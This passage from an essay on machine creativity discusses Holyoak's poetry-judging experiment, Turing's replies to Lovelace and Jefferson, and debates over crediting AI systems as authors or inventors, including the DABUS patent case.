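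Two judges can't show much, because two people guessing would both be right one time in four. Five judges would all have to be right to bring that chance below one in twenty, and even then the experiment would have tested only one pair of poems. Holyoak chose the judges, wrote one of the poems himself, and gave the model a single attempt with no chance to revise. The older judge pointed out that a person could have written the machine's poem, since there are plenty of bad human poets. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, non-expert readers preferred AI poems and often took them for human work.

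Holyoak's account of the writing is more informative than the judges' verdict. His theme and most of his images came from his own life, and he kept working until the form suited them. But one metaphor came from needing a rhyme. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary and arrived at "last year's first snowflake", a metaphor for something beautiful that nobody can recover, although it never snows where he lives. Language models can work in a similar way. Researchers at Anthropic found that when one of the company's models starts a new line of verse, it already represents possible rhyming words, which influence the rest of the line. Starting from a rhyme doesn't make Holyoak's metaphor uncreative, so it isn't a reason to call the model's lines uncreative.

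Holyoak thinks the essential difference between human and machine art is authenticity. Unlike a shoe, which is anything that protects a foot, a footprint must come from a foot, and something that only looks like one is a fake. If good art must express a real person's experience, then machine art is always fake, however good it looks. This requirement seems plausible for the lines about his newborn son, which depend partly on him having held the baby. It is less plausible for art in general, since novelists describe lives they haven't lived. Holyoak accepts that authenticity matters far less outside the arts, where we would welcome a cure for cancer wherever it came from.

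### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Holyoak quotes the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Alan Turing answered Jefferson a year later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He also replied to Ada Lovelace's older objection that Babbage's engine had no pretensions to originate anything but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

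One meaning Turing considered is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that there may be nothing new under the sun, since nobody can be sure that their original work didn't grow from a seed a teacher planted or from following well-known principles. Hausman rejects causal explanation because it would imply that nothing is new, which Hausman considers absurd. Turing accepts that implication for the sake of argument, and points out that people would then be no better off than machines.

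In reply to the objection that machines can never surprise us, Turing wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was often because he had calculated carelessly, but he thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Someone who wrote a program knows its instructions but usually has to run it to find out what follows from them. Surprise is still a weak test of creativity, because dice can also surprise us.

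Turing's best reply to Lovelace concerns machines that learn. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. Its teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it, so it would be odd to insist that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This describes today's models well. Their developers write the training procedure, but they can't state the rules that a trained model uses to write a poem, and they didn't know how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lovelace was right about a machine that only carries out explicit instructions. A defender of her objection could still say that the developers chose the goal of training, but that concerns who set the machine's aims, not what it can originate.

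Turing replied to Jefferson that we can't observe other people's feelings either, and we judge by what they do. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests a winter's day, it says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick. Current models can hold conversations like this, and when Holyoak asked GPT-5 to interpret "The Sifter", he found nothing to dispute in its reading.

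But a machine that learned from millions of critics could discuss a poem well without feeling anything, so its answers about the poem are better evidence of understanding than of emotion. Jefferson required the machine to write the sonnet because of emotions it felt. Whether a machine feels any emotion is a question about consciousness, which no test of its poetry can answer.

### Authorship, responsibility and standing

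People have to decide whom to credit before philosophers agree on whether machines can be creative. According to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Anthropic lists Claude as an author of papers, while OpenAI lists the company as the author of its papers.

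These practices conflict less than they seem to, because an author's name shows both who did the work and who will answer for it. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told researchers not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for whether a paper is accurate and honest. Someone could accept that rule and still think a chatbot had the paper's best idea, or sign the Leiden Declaration and still believe that Claude is creative.

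Leaving a machine out of the record can mislead readers, though. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the problem with Claude, described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Crediting only Alpöge would have given readers a false idea of how the proof came about. Naming only Claude would have hidden his guidance, and either choice could hide the mathematicians whose work the model learned from. A written statement of who or what did each part would be more accurate than a list of names, and less open to commercial motives, since a company that sells a model gains from presenting it as an author.

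Whether a machine can legally be an inventor is a separate question from whether it is creative. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for American patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against him because the patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The judges said they didn't need to consider the nature of invention. Evidence that machines are creative wouldn't change the statute, though a legislature could change it without settling that question.

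Pearson and his colleagues worry that calling AI creative may lead people to treat it as a moral agent, with serious consequences for society. But whether something is creative is a separate question from its moral status. It would be wrong to hurt a newborn baby even though the baby has created nothing, and evolution can't be wronged even if it is creative.
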